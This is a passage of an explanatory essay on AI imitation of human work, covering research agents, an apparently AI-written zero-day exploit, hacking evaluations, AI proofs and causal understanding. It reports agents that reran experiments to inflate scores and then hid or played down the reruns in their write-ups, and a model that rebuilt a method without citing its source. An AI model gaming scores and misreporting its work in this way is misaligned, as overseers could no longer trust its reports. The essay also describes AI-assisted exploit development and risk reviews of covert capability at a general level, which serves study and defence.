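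*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI with a clearer measure of success. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch compared their results with a training method recently invented by humans, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the paper that introduced it. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after a correction for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

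Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. Scores vary by chance, so the best of ten runs of a useless method typically scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also made the methods sound more original than they were.

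These agents repeated experiments to take advantage of chance, which repetition normally guards against. But this is a poor example of cargo-cult imitation, because the reruns had a purpose, raising the score. The fault lies more with what the models were trying to maximise. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, perhaps because their agents had no single number to increase.

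Epoch also tried two newer models that had probably seen the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method, without saying where the method came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but gave up after several negative experiments. Since the method was known to work, the problem was most likely in Fable 5.1's version or its tests. The agent in the detector project also treated a few failures as decisive.

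Language models are probably capable of using evidence well. The AI company Prime Intellect compared models on a research task in which they could keep testing changes and building on those that helped. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method. Even the strongest models have trouble with some professional work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

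### Did the agents learn this from published papers?

The habit plausibly comes from published research. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out that papers mostly record what worked, and leave out failed experiments, abandoned ideas and the practical knowledge of a laboratory. They conclude that a model trained on such papers can't learn when to give up a hypothesis. Two of them also worked on the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent.

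Their best evidence that failures are worth recording comes from a 2016 experiment on making new crystals. A program trained partly on unpublished failed attempts chose better conditions for making the crystals than experienced chemists did. This shows that failures contain useful information, but it doesn't show that leaving them out makes a language model ignore its results. Language models are also trained on plenty of text in which people change their minds, such as discussions of software bugs.

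Nobody seems to have run the copying test, which would involve training one model on finished papers and another on the same papers with the failed attempts added. The function test would be easier, since researchers could remove a test and its result from an agent's history and see whether its answer changed. The answer probably wouldn't have changed in the molecule trace, but agents could hardly have identified the ions in a solution without doing any tests.

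The agents may also have ignored results for more ordinary reasons. Those in the April study had only 20 to 40 calls to the model for each task, so they sometimes had good reason to stop investigating. When a trace grew too long, the scaffold cut earlier tool results to 100 characters, so the agent could no longer use the rest. Neither explanation fits the molecule trace well, because the agent had just read the result and stated what it showed.

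Another possible cause is training that scores only the final answer. It rewards a lucky guess as much as a careful investigation and gives no direct credit for revising a bad hypothesis. Ríos-García and colleagues want developers to train models on the quality of their reasoning.

Outcome feedback may still teach some research skills. Inherent's *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes Faraday, a fairly small model trained with reinforcement learning to reproduce figures from published papers without seeing the original figures. It did this better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, including in fields it hadn't trained on. But researchers had already chosen each question and found the answer, so Faraday didn't have to decide when to abandon an idea.

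Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics from their argument because a proof checker can find a mistake within seconds, and AI systems have already produced computer-checked proofs of major conjectures. In the natural sciences, making and testing a new material can take months, and someone still has to interpret the result.

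## Does imitation limit dangerous capability? An attack program with tutorial comments

A case from May 2026 suggests that many of the copied features described so far would not make AI systems less capable of dangerous work. Imitation might limit that capability when a system copies the form of human work but misses what makes it succeed, since an attack program that doesn't run is little threat.

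### The program Google found

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that criminals had planned a large-scale attack using a program probably written with AI. The program exploited a flaw in a popular web-based tool for administering computer systems. It was a zero-day exploit, meaning that the tool's makers didn't know about the flaw and so had had zero days to fix it. Google warned the makers before the attack began.

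The code read like a lesson, with a great many explanatory comments, a detailed help menu and textbook formatting. It also gave the flaw a severity score. Security specialists rate known flaws on a standard scale from 0 to 10, and public write-ups often quote the rating. This flaw wasn't public, and the score was made up.

Because of these features, the Google Threat Intelligence Group had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped the criminals find and exploit the flaw. The claim that AI helped find it is less certain. O'Brien (2026), in *‘It’s here’: Google issues dire warning after catching hackers using AI*, reported evidence that the criminals had used a language model to discover the flaw. But according to CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it*, Google had not yet determined whether AI had discovered it. Comments in a finished program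 are evidence of who wrote it, but only weak evidence of who found the flaw. Google's analysts also point out that the flaw was a logic error, which language models are good at noticing and ordinary scanners tend to miss, so discovery by AI is plausible but unproven.

The published accounts also differ on how well the program worked. Google's report says it could exploit the flaw, mentions no faults that limited it, and says only that Google's own intervention may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) also calls the program "working", but says errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with its use. So the program could probably exploit the flaw, and the criminals may have made mistakes in using it. None of these accounts attributes any problem to the comments, the formatting or the invented score.

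Most of these features would pass the function test, since comments and an unused severity score would not affect what the program does. The help menu may be an exception, because several criminals were working together and some may have needed instructions.

Nobody has published a copying test, and outsiders would struggle to run one without knowing which model the criminals used. Google thought the model was neither its own Gemini nor Anthropic's Claude Mythos. As the analysts noted, the teaching style resembles code that models are trained on, but a model could also have learned that style from graders who reward well-explained code.

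The useless features helped Google recognise the program as AI-written, but they needn't have stopped it from working. Because Google relied on these features, we can't tell from this case how many AI-written attacks lack them. A criminal could also remove one of these clues by deleting the comments.

Other attackers deliberately add code that the attack doesn't need. The same report describes two malicious programs, linked to suspected Russian attackers, that contain long stretches of such code. One of them checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. The extra code seems to be there to make the program look harmless, so a function test that measured only the attack would wrongly class it as useless. The other program has explanatory comments, apparently written by the model, that identify the unused blocks of code. These comments helped the analysts recognise the camouflage.

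Human imperfections can also serve as camouflage. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes a platform for influencing political opinion whose operators asked for camera flaws in generated photographs. Such flaws are incidental in real photographs, but the operators wanted them so that the fakes would pass for smartphone shots.

### Where imitation might be a real limit

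The argument that imitation limits capability is stronger for work that leaves few useful records. Programmers have published enormous amounts of code, much of it with tests and discussions of what went wrong. But laboratory scientists may write "mix gently" in a procedure without recording what they know from practice, such as how gently to mix, what a healthy sample looks like and which step usually fails. Bisht and colleagues pointed out that published papers leave out much of this knowledge.

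A model trained on such papers could reproduce a procedure word for word and still lack what makes it work, like the trainee electrician without the wooden leg. Small gaps also add up. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of going right, all ten go right about 35% of the time. If each has a 70% chance, all ten go right less than 3% of the time.

Slow trials make the gaps harder to close. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts works is

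1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Those attempts take five hours if each is a program that runs for a minute, but nearly six years if each is an experiment that takes a week.

The formula leaves out learning. Someone who can tell which step failed can repair that step instead of starting again. The formula also leaves out shared mistakes. If every attempt relies on the same bad assumption, the true value of p may be zero, and in that case repetition achieves nothing until somebody questions the assumption.

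This argument has some force for any dangerous work that depends on physical skill, but it is weaker when a person at the bench works with the AI. That person can describe what happened, send a photograph and ask what to change, which supplies some of the feedback that the model's training lacked. The gap in the records would also hinder a human who had learned only from papers, so it is more a lack of information than a fault of imitation. Better records would reduce the gap, as records of failed attempts did for the crystal-making program.

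Some evidence fits the pattern this argument predicts, that models do best where they can check their work. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

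One research task is weak evidence, though, and METR did not attribute the poor choices to imitation. Quick feedback isn't always enough either. In Epoch AI's test of inventing training methods, the models could measure every attempt and still fell far short of the human method.

### Proofs that no human had written

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence that learning from human text doesn't confine a model to what humans have already done. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Scott Aaronson (2026) reported the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

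The statement concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, called a matrix. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are:

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

In a larger grid, each product takes one number from every row and every column. The determinant adds some of these products and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all. A grid with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, far too many to compute one by one. The minus signs make possible a shortcut for the determinant that takes on the order of 20³, or 8,000, steps. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut over ordinary numbers. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

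The models had no human proof of this to copy. They probably used human methods, but combining known methods into a proof that specialists had failed to find for more than four decades differs from reproducing an example.

Another result from the same autumn shows that models can go beyond their human examples while still depending heavily on them. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of outside experts accepted it, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, objected that the proof didn't properly credit the human work it rests on.

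A proof checker gives unusually strict outcome feedback. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before, so it rejects text that merely resembles mathematics. A system that can keep submitting drafts can use the checker to find and fix invalid steps. AlphaGo Zero got a similar check on its moves by playing against itself.

A proof checker does not remove harmless habits, so a correct proof may still contain plenty of cargo-cult imitation. Lean will accept a proof that contains an unused lemma, much as a computer will run a program full of needless comments.

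A finished Lean file shows that the proof is correct, but it doesn't show how the model found it or how much outcome feedback in training contributed to the model's ability. These proofs therefore can't rule out that imitation alone could have produced them. If it could, imitation limits capability less than the argument supposes, which is no reason to worry less about danger.

Software provides a similar check, because a program can be run. METR reported in June 2026 that agents could recreate complex programs, including some that would take people weeks, without seeing the source code. The agents had to use a different programming language from the original, so they couldn't just repeat its code from memory.

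### How good Claude Mythos Preview was at hacking

An attacker trying to break into software can often find out within seconds whether an attempt succeeded, which makes hacking more like proving a theorem than working in a laboratory. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. Sceptics suspected that this ability was exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw from developing a way to exploit it.

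For the second skill, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons found the two models about equal, partly because they used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview and partly because several older benchmarks were so easy that strong models got similar scores.

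The evidence about finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, so the organisations may have found more flaws just because they searched more. Earlier models were also already good at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

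Epoch AI suggests that the model's practical advantage was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. Its skill at exploiting flaws probably helped, because a model that can write and run an exploit can test whether a flaw is real instead of only imitating security reports and possibly describing a flaw that doesn't exist.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, but said it hadn't found entirely new classes of flaw. Attackers don't need a new class of flaw when familiar ones remain in so much software, so this would be a weak limit on danger, even if it is a sign that the model was still working within the patterns of its human examples.

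Some attackers have tried to use imitation, according to the Google Threat Intelligence Group, which saw them experiment with a tool that gave a model a digest of more than 85,000 past flaws to help it inspect code as an expert would. If such a tool works, copying human examples increases the danger.

The benchmarks may not capture the limits of Mythos Preview's ability. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But the journalist Tom Quinn noted that the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. A real defender may notice an intruder and respond, which makes careless trial and error riskier than in a simulation.

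By November, criminals had automated part of this loop. Riley reports that Google had found a system on an attacker's server that studied published security fixes, drafted attacks on the flaws they revealed and ran the drafts with no human involved. Two months earlier, Google had said it hadn't seen a fully autonomous system used against real targets. The server also held data stolen from victims, but that doesn't prove that the automated attacks obtained it.

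This system had examples to work from, since a security fix shows roughly where the old flaw was. It also had outcome feedback, at least in principle, because it ran what it wrote. Google's analysts thought attackers might find working from fixes more efficient than looking for unknown flaws. They also noted that automated attack systems leave a noisy trail, which for now makes them easier to detect. That trail may help defenders more than tutorial comments do, because an attacker can't remove it just by editing the file.

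### Why METR judged the risk low

Evidence that models can do dangerous things doesn't show that they will cause a catastrophe. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A main claim of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was that the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm undetected.

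Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion of that assessment. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because training or the company's safeguards had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

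The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

This is not good evidence that imitation keeps AI systems harmless. A model's capabilities may be limited because it loses track of long tasks, misjudges evidence or can't hide what it is doing, and copied human habits need not cause any of these. The review also concerns harm that a model might do in pursuit of its own aims. The criminals in May supplied the aim themselves, so they needed much less from the model. A low risk of harm from a model's own aims is therefore little evidence that the risk from human misuse is low.

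The limit may not last long either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a separate danger, that AI systems will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's 38 software tasks also weren't hard enough to show the upper limit of Claude Mythos 5's abilities, and Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved.

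Some of the remaining limits could still come from imitation. For example, Kirgis and colleagues suspected that their research agents had learned from people to stop early. If they are right, the habit does hold the agents back, but it would be a poor safeguard because an instruction to keep working might remove it. Similarly, one cut to the training recordings was enough to get Cowling's robot arm moving.

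Evaluators could check for this by running the same dangerous-capability test twice, once as usual and once with the suspected habit corrected. For example, they could tell the agent how fast it works or set the scaffold to prevent it from finishing early. If the score rose sharply in the second run, the usual test would have understated what the model could do for anyone who made the same small change.

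## What the cases say about causal understanding

The table sorts the main cases by the kind of feature the system may have copied and lists which of the two tests each case passed. "Neither" means that nobody has properly run either test.

| Case | Kind of feature | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: continuing the last action, as with the brake light | A sign or effect taken for a cause | Nearly both, in a video game with an added cue |
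| Robot arms: idle start | Useful at most to the operator | Both |
| Robot arms: slow pace | Useful mainly to the operator | Copying, and function in part |
| Robot arms: choosing the task by the camera angle | A sign or effect taken for a cause | Both |
| AlphaStar: needless clicks | Useful at most to human players | Neither |
| Code: bugs repeated from earlier code | No use to anyone | Both |
| Code: missing safety checks | Form without the working part | Both |
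| Code: needless error handling | No use to anyone | Function in part |
| Machines: catapults that can't throw | Form without the working part | Neither |
| Plans: durations in weeks | Useful only to human teams | Neither |
| Research: tests whose results the agent ignored | Form without the working part | Neither |
| Attack program: tutorial comments and an invented score | No use to anyone | Neither, though it would probably pass the function test |

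The clearest passes come from experiments in which researchers could easily change the examples, by trimming robot recordings or swapping a neighbouring file of code. Most cases where the suspected source is a language model's training data remain open, because outsiders can't change that data. The results in the table therefore partly reflect how easy each case is to test.

The cases also differ in what the system knew. The imaginary braking network had learned only that the light and the brake go together. The coding agents knew more, since they could usually find the missing safety check when researchers asked them to review their own code. The research agent correctly said that its result ruled out a molecule, then submitted that molecule anyway. Gemini's catapults, by contrast, failed because Gemini often couldn't work out where the parts were. A system can evidently copy a harmful feature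 even when it knows enough to reject it, so passing both tests doesn't prove that it lacks causal understanding.

### Predicting the effect of a change

A testable definition of causal understanding is the ability to predict what happens when someone changes something, not only what usually occurs together. A falling barometer often comes before a storm, so a person who knows only that pattern can forecast the weather fairly well. A person who understands barometers can also predict that pushing the needle down won't bring rain.

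Levine's *Cargo Cult AI* describes a neural network for finding pneumonia in chest X-rays that learned to associate the disease with a metal token placed on patients before the scan. The network also did much worse on images from other hospitals. The token helped predict who had pneumonia, but removing it would not change whether a patient had the disease.

Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and a system may have it for one subject and lack it for another. It doesn't require consciousness or an ability to explain things in words.

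The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes between intervention questions, about what would happen if we did something, and counterfactual questions, about what would have happened in a particular case if we had acted differently. Suppose trials show that two treatments each cure half of all patients. That answers the intervention question, but it doesn't tell us whether a patient who died on one treatment would have lived on the other, because the treatments might cure the same half of patients or opposite halves.

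### What robust performance requires

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a theorem that connects causal understanding to good performance. It says that any agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. "Adapt" means that after every change, the agent's regret stays small:

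E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy] ≤ δ

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent chooses perfectly, its decisions reveal exactly which variables influence which, and with what probabilities. If its average score falls short of the best possible by at most a small amount δ, its decisions reveal an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to δ. They also prove the converse, that an agent with a good causal model has enough information to adapt well.

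For a small example, suppose an agent decides each morning whether to take in the washing. Taking it in costs 1 in effort, and leaving it out in a storm costs 4, so the best choice is to take it in whenever the chance of a storm is above 1/4. Imagine testers who can control the weather. They force a storm with probability p, otherwise leave nature alone, and tell the agent what p is. If the natural chance of a storm is q, the total chance is

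p + (1 − p)q

If a perfect agent starts taking the washing in when p passes 1/16, then q must be 0.2, because 1/16 + 15/16 × 0.2 = 1/4. The testers repeat the experiment with the air pressure forced low, and the agent switches at a smaller p. When they force the barometer's needle down instead, the switching point doesn't change. The testers have learned from the agent's choices alone that air pressure affects storms and the needle doesn't. The proof works in much the same way, by finding the mixtures of changes at which the best decision switches.

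The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent must cope with changes to every variable that matters, including those it can't observe. These changes include fixing a variable at some value, shifting it, and random mixtures of such changes.
- The agent knows what has changed. This makes its task easier, so an agent that adapts without being told needs at least as much causal knowledge.
- Some changes must alter the best decision. Otherwise the agent could succeed by always doing the same thing.
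- The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its score. Taking in washing doesn't change the weather, but braking does change what a driver faces next.

The theorem also leaves out a few finely balanced environments in which a variable has an effect that never influences the average score.

Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop the assumption about the agent's decisions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) later covered agents that act over many steps. The earlier proofs required good performance on every task, but Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, required it only on average. In Nayebi's version, the agent bets on how often an action will work, for example by choosing between "at most 30 times in 100" and "more than 30 times in 100". If it switches sides when the cutoff is about 30, it is treating the action's chance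 of success as roughly 30%. Even from a perfect record on such bets, we can learn only the effects of interventions, which generally aren't enough to answer counterfactual questions.

These theorems don't settle what a particular model has learned, because real models rarely meet their conditions. The robot policies that scored above 90% on LIBERO failed when a bottle was in a new place, so we can infer very little about them from the theorems. Nayebi stresses that an agent has to learn only the distinctions its tasks test. An agent that has to succeed just once, in one step, may not need an accurate model.

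The theorems also don't guarantee that training will produce a causal model. If the training data fit two causal explanations equally well and nothing else separates them, no learner can tell which is true. Bad performance doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing, as the coding agents showed.

Training on prediction alone can sometimes produce something like a causal model. Richens and Everitt point to a small language model that was trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board, even for positions that couldn't occur in its training data. This shows that predicting the next item in a sequence can teach a model more than which items go together. But Othello has a few fixed rules, so the result doesn't show that models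 learn the causes of pneumonia equally well.

### Models that treat their own guesses as evidence

An imitator can also misread its own actions. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results that leave out what the expert knew.

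When the model sees the expert open box 1, it can correctly infer that the prize is there. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random, since the expert chose each box half the time. If it picks box 1 and treats that choice as it would the expert's, it infers that the prize is certainly there, though the chance is still one half.

Write θ for the location of the prize, a for the action and o for what the model then sees. After an expert's action, the right way to update is

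P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

and after the model's own action it is

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the chance that the expert would have chosen a if the prize were at θ. The expert's choice carried information about the prize, but the model's doesn't. The model can still learn from what it finds in the box.

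The same mistake could also explain why the cars stay stopped. A human driver who has stopped probably had a reason, perhaps one the camera doesn't show, but a stop that the policy made by mistake is not evidence of a reason. Similarly, a language model may guess at a fact and then continue as though a knowledgeable writer had stated it. Research agents that inherited the late steps of a failed run often failed too, which fits this account, though some of them had also inherited a nearly used-up sample.

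Ortega and colleagues show that the error disappears if the model can see everything the expert relied on, and that training can teach a model to treat the expert's actions as evidence and its own as interventions. They don't measure how often large language models make the error. Reinforcement learning should make it less common, because a model that trains on the results of its own guesses can learn that many of them are wrong.

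### The argument over mimicry

Levine thinks that neural networks lack causal understanding altogether, and that providing it will require new kinds of algorithm. One of Levine's examples is whether the sound of a drum determines its shape. Mathematicians proved in the 1990s that drums of different shapes can sound exactly the same. A network trained on recordings would go on guessing shapes, and Levine argues that it could not ask whether the question had a unique answer.

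Levine was writing about models of GPT-4's generation. Keller and Eisenmann report in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) that language models have since reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, so it is no longer true that systems built on neural networks can't reason abstractly. Levine has a better case that data alone often can't reveal causes, though people have the same problem and get around it by doing experiments.

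Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) make a narrower sceptical claim in a more recent paper, *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* They argue that language models produce text that resembles an inference from effects to causes, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it rained. In their view, the models have learned how such explanations usually go and don't check them against the world. They accept that other systems can do the checking, but think this confirms that the model itself doesn't.

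That is a fair description of a model that writes one answer and stops. It matters less for an agent that can run a program and read the error, since the agent as a whole checks its work. The research agents are a better example for the sceptics because they could check their explanations and sometimes ignored the results.

#### Tests of tool choice

*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023) reports the best-known experiment on the sceptical side. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik asked people and models how to do a job without the usual tool, such as drawing a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler, which people associate with a compass; a teapot with a round bottom, which would work; and a stove. Separately, they asked the same people and models which object went best with the compass. The table gives the percentage of expected answers.

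| | Goes best with the tool | Would do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9 | 58.2 |

Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for inventing new uses of tools. An earlier version of their article, *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), describes a second test with a machine that lights up when certain blocks are placed on it. Four-year-olds worked out which blocks mattered by trying them. Language models that received the children's observations in words struggled to do the same. The machine test is closer to a test of causal discovery because the machine was new and its rule wasn't in any book, although only the children chose their own experiments.

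In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) dispute Yiu and colleagues' interpretation of the tool-choice scores. GPT-4 scored 9.3 points below the children, but the children scored 10.5 points below the adults, and nobody concluded that children can't find new uses for tools. Gjerde and colleagues then wrote 20 new questions, so that models couldn't have memorised the answers, and added a second tempting wrong option to each. The 100 people they tested averaged about 86%. GPT-4o scored 12 to 14 points lower when it had to answer at once, but reached 85% when told to assess each object before choosing. So the earlier gap was at least partly due to the use of an older model and the way researchers had asked the question.

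Choosing from a short list is easier than inventing a tool. *Lomekwi* (2026) cites evidence that children can invent a tool only years after they can use a similar one that someone shows them.

Newer models still had trouble on a harder test. In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including some from the GPT-5 family, a large set of problems that require using an ordinary object for an unusual job. For example, a key might open a sealed box because it has a hard, sharp tip. Models often chose a plausible object, but their scores fell by more than 60% when they also had to identify the right part and the property that made it work. This resembles the catapults that had an arm and a pivot but couldn't throw. But a language model helped build the answer key, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been workable.

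There seem to be no repeats of these experiments on the strongest models of late 2026.

#### When "mere imitation" can't be disproved

In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro argues that many sceptics have made their position impossible to refute. They take a model's failures as proof that it doesn't understand, and dismiss its successes as imitation. Gilestro compares this with the reception of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman who published a book of poetry in 1773. Eighteen prominent Bostonians had examined her and confirmed that she wrote the poems, but Thomas Jefferson still dismissed them as "below the dignity of criticism". Gilestro says that the moral situations aren't comparable, and that only the form of the argument is the same.

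As part of that argument, critics discount a model's answer because similar material was in its training data, but nobody discounts a lawyer's knowledge because it came from books. This comparison is a good reply to people who reject every success, but a weaker one when a model's results differ measurably between datasets. For example, GPT-4o reproduced known bugs far more often from a famous old collection than from a newer one. Memorisation is a reasonable explanation, and researchers can test it with new problems.

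Keller and Eisenmann also reject the argument that a model trained to predict text must have memorised its patterns. They describe a test where a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 could answer that the person would expect chocolate, but it sometimes gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. Later researchers found that many such errors went away when they spelled out what the change implied, for instance that the person could see the popcorn. Those errors came at least partly from a gap in the model's knowledge of transparent bags, even though they look like the result of memorising the puzzle.

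People may do more pattern matching than the sceptics assume. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short problems about everyday causes, each with two possible answers. People were right 71% of the time, and the problems they found hard also tended to be hard for the models. In one set of problems, something is on a table and someone turns on the stove. When the item was coffee, 79% of answers correctly said that it would get colder, but when it was stew, fewer than 1% did.

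A second group tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same problem again, so the errors weren't just carelessness. But some of them may not be causal errors. For example, a reader could reasonably assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew.

Studdiford and Lupyan also examined components inside some of the models. Some responded mainly to the particular objects in a problem, such as a painting or a mountain, and others responded to the relation, such as "north of". Switching off the object-sensitive components made the models' answers much less like people's, while switching off the relation-sensitive ones had less effect than switching off components at random. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning, but they don't rule out that either also has abstract causal models.

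DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, well above the human average. Their answers were less like people's because they avoided common human mistakes. The researchers couldn't examine how the best models avoided them, so the evidence about internal components comes from weaker models. Still, mistakes that most people also make are weak evidence that a model lacks causal understanding.

### Needless steps and a faster wheel

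People copy useless features as well, sometimes more than other apes do. In 2005, the psychologists Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children of three and four how to get a reward out of a box with a stick, and included some steps that did nothing. Both groups copied the useless steps when the box was opaque. When it was transparent, so they could see which steps mattered, the chimpanzees mostly skipped the useless ones but the children kept copying them. Derek Lyons and colleagues reported in 2007 that children did this even after experimenters had taught them to spot unnecessary actions and told them to leave those out.

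Psychologists call this overimitation. Yiu and colleagues note that adults do it too, and that it may help people pass on complicated skills accurately. But children who are trying to learn a skill tend to leave out failed attempts and obvious mistakes, which plain behaviour cloning copies along with everything else.

Copying an unexplained step is often sensible. If the step takes one minute and leaving out a necessary step would ruin eight hours (480 minutes) of work, copying is worthwhile when there is more than a 1 in 480 chance that the step matters. Someone who can see how the task works, or can safely try it without the step, has less reason to copy. A coding agent is often in that position, because it can delete a puzzling line and run the program again.

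People can also improve a technology without understanding it better. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) compares three versions of an experiment with a wheel that rolls down a one-metre track. Each of the wheel's four spokes has a weight that can slide towards or away from the hub. Participants form chains of five. Each person has five attempts to make the wheel faster, and sees the settings and results of the previous person's last two attempts.

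In the first version, run in Lille and published in 2019, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first people in the chains to 145.7 for the fifth. The fastest possible speed was about 154. Each participant also predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The average score on this test barely changed, from 4.60 to 4.47 out of 10.

Other chains in Lille could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels didn't improve any faster. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the hub and where the centre of mass is. Most of the relevant inherited theories covered only one of these factors. People who received such a theory understood that factor better and the other one worse, partly because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

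Högberg and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg and found the same general trends. But a team in Lyon that had partly repeated it concluded that people's reasoning about physical objects did contribute. In all three versions, a new participant's first wheel was usually a little slower than the ones before it, which suggests that people began by trying their own ideas. Högberg and colleagues think the experiment records only what people do and can't establish how they think.

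The experiment still shows that a chain of people can produce a nearly optimal wheel while scoring no better on questions about it. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* concludes that selectively copying successful solutions is enough for this kind of improvement. The wheel's measured speed gave people feedback on outcomes, and reinforcement learning uses similar feedback to improve a policy. A well-designed machine or a winning strategy therefore doesn't by itself prove that its maker understands why it works.

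A lack of causal understanding matters when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives the example of manioc, a root that can be poisonous unless people prepare it properly. Communities have passed on the method for generations without knowing what each step does. That works as long as they have the same plant and materials. If a material runs out, people can't tell which substitutes are safe unless they understand the step that used it.

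Researchers could give a model that designs catapults the same kind of test that the people with the wheel took. They would show it pairs of catapults that differ in one part and ask which will throw farther, before the simulator runs either one.

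## What copied form means for people who check AI work

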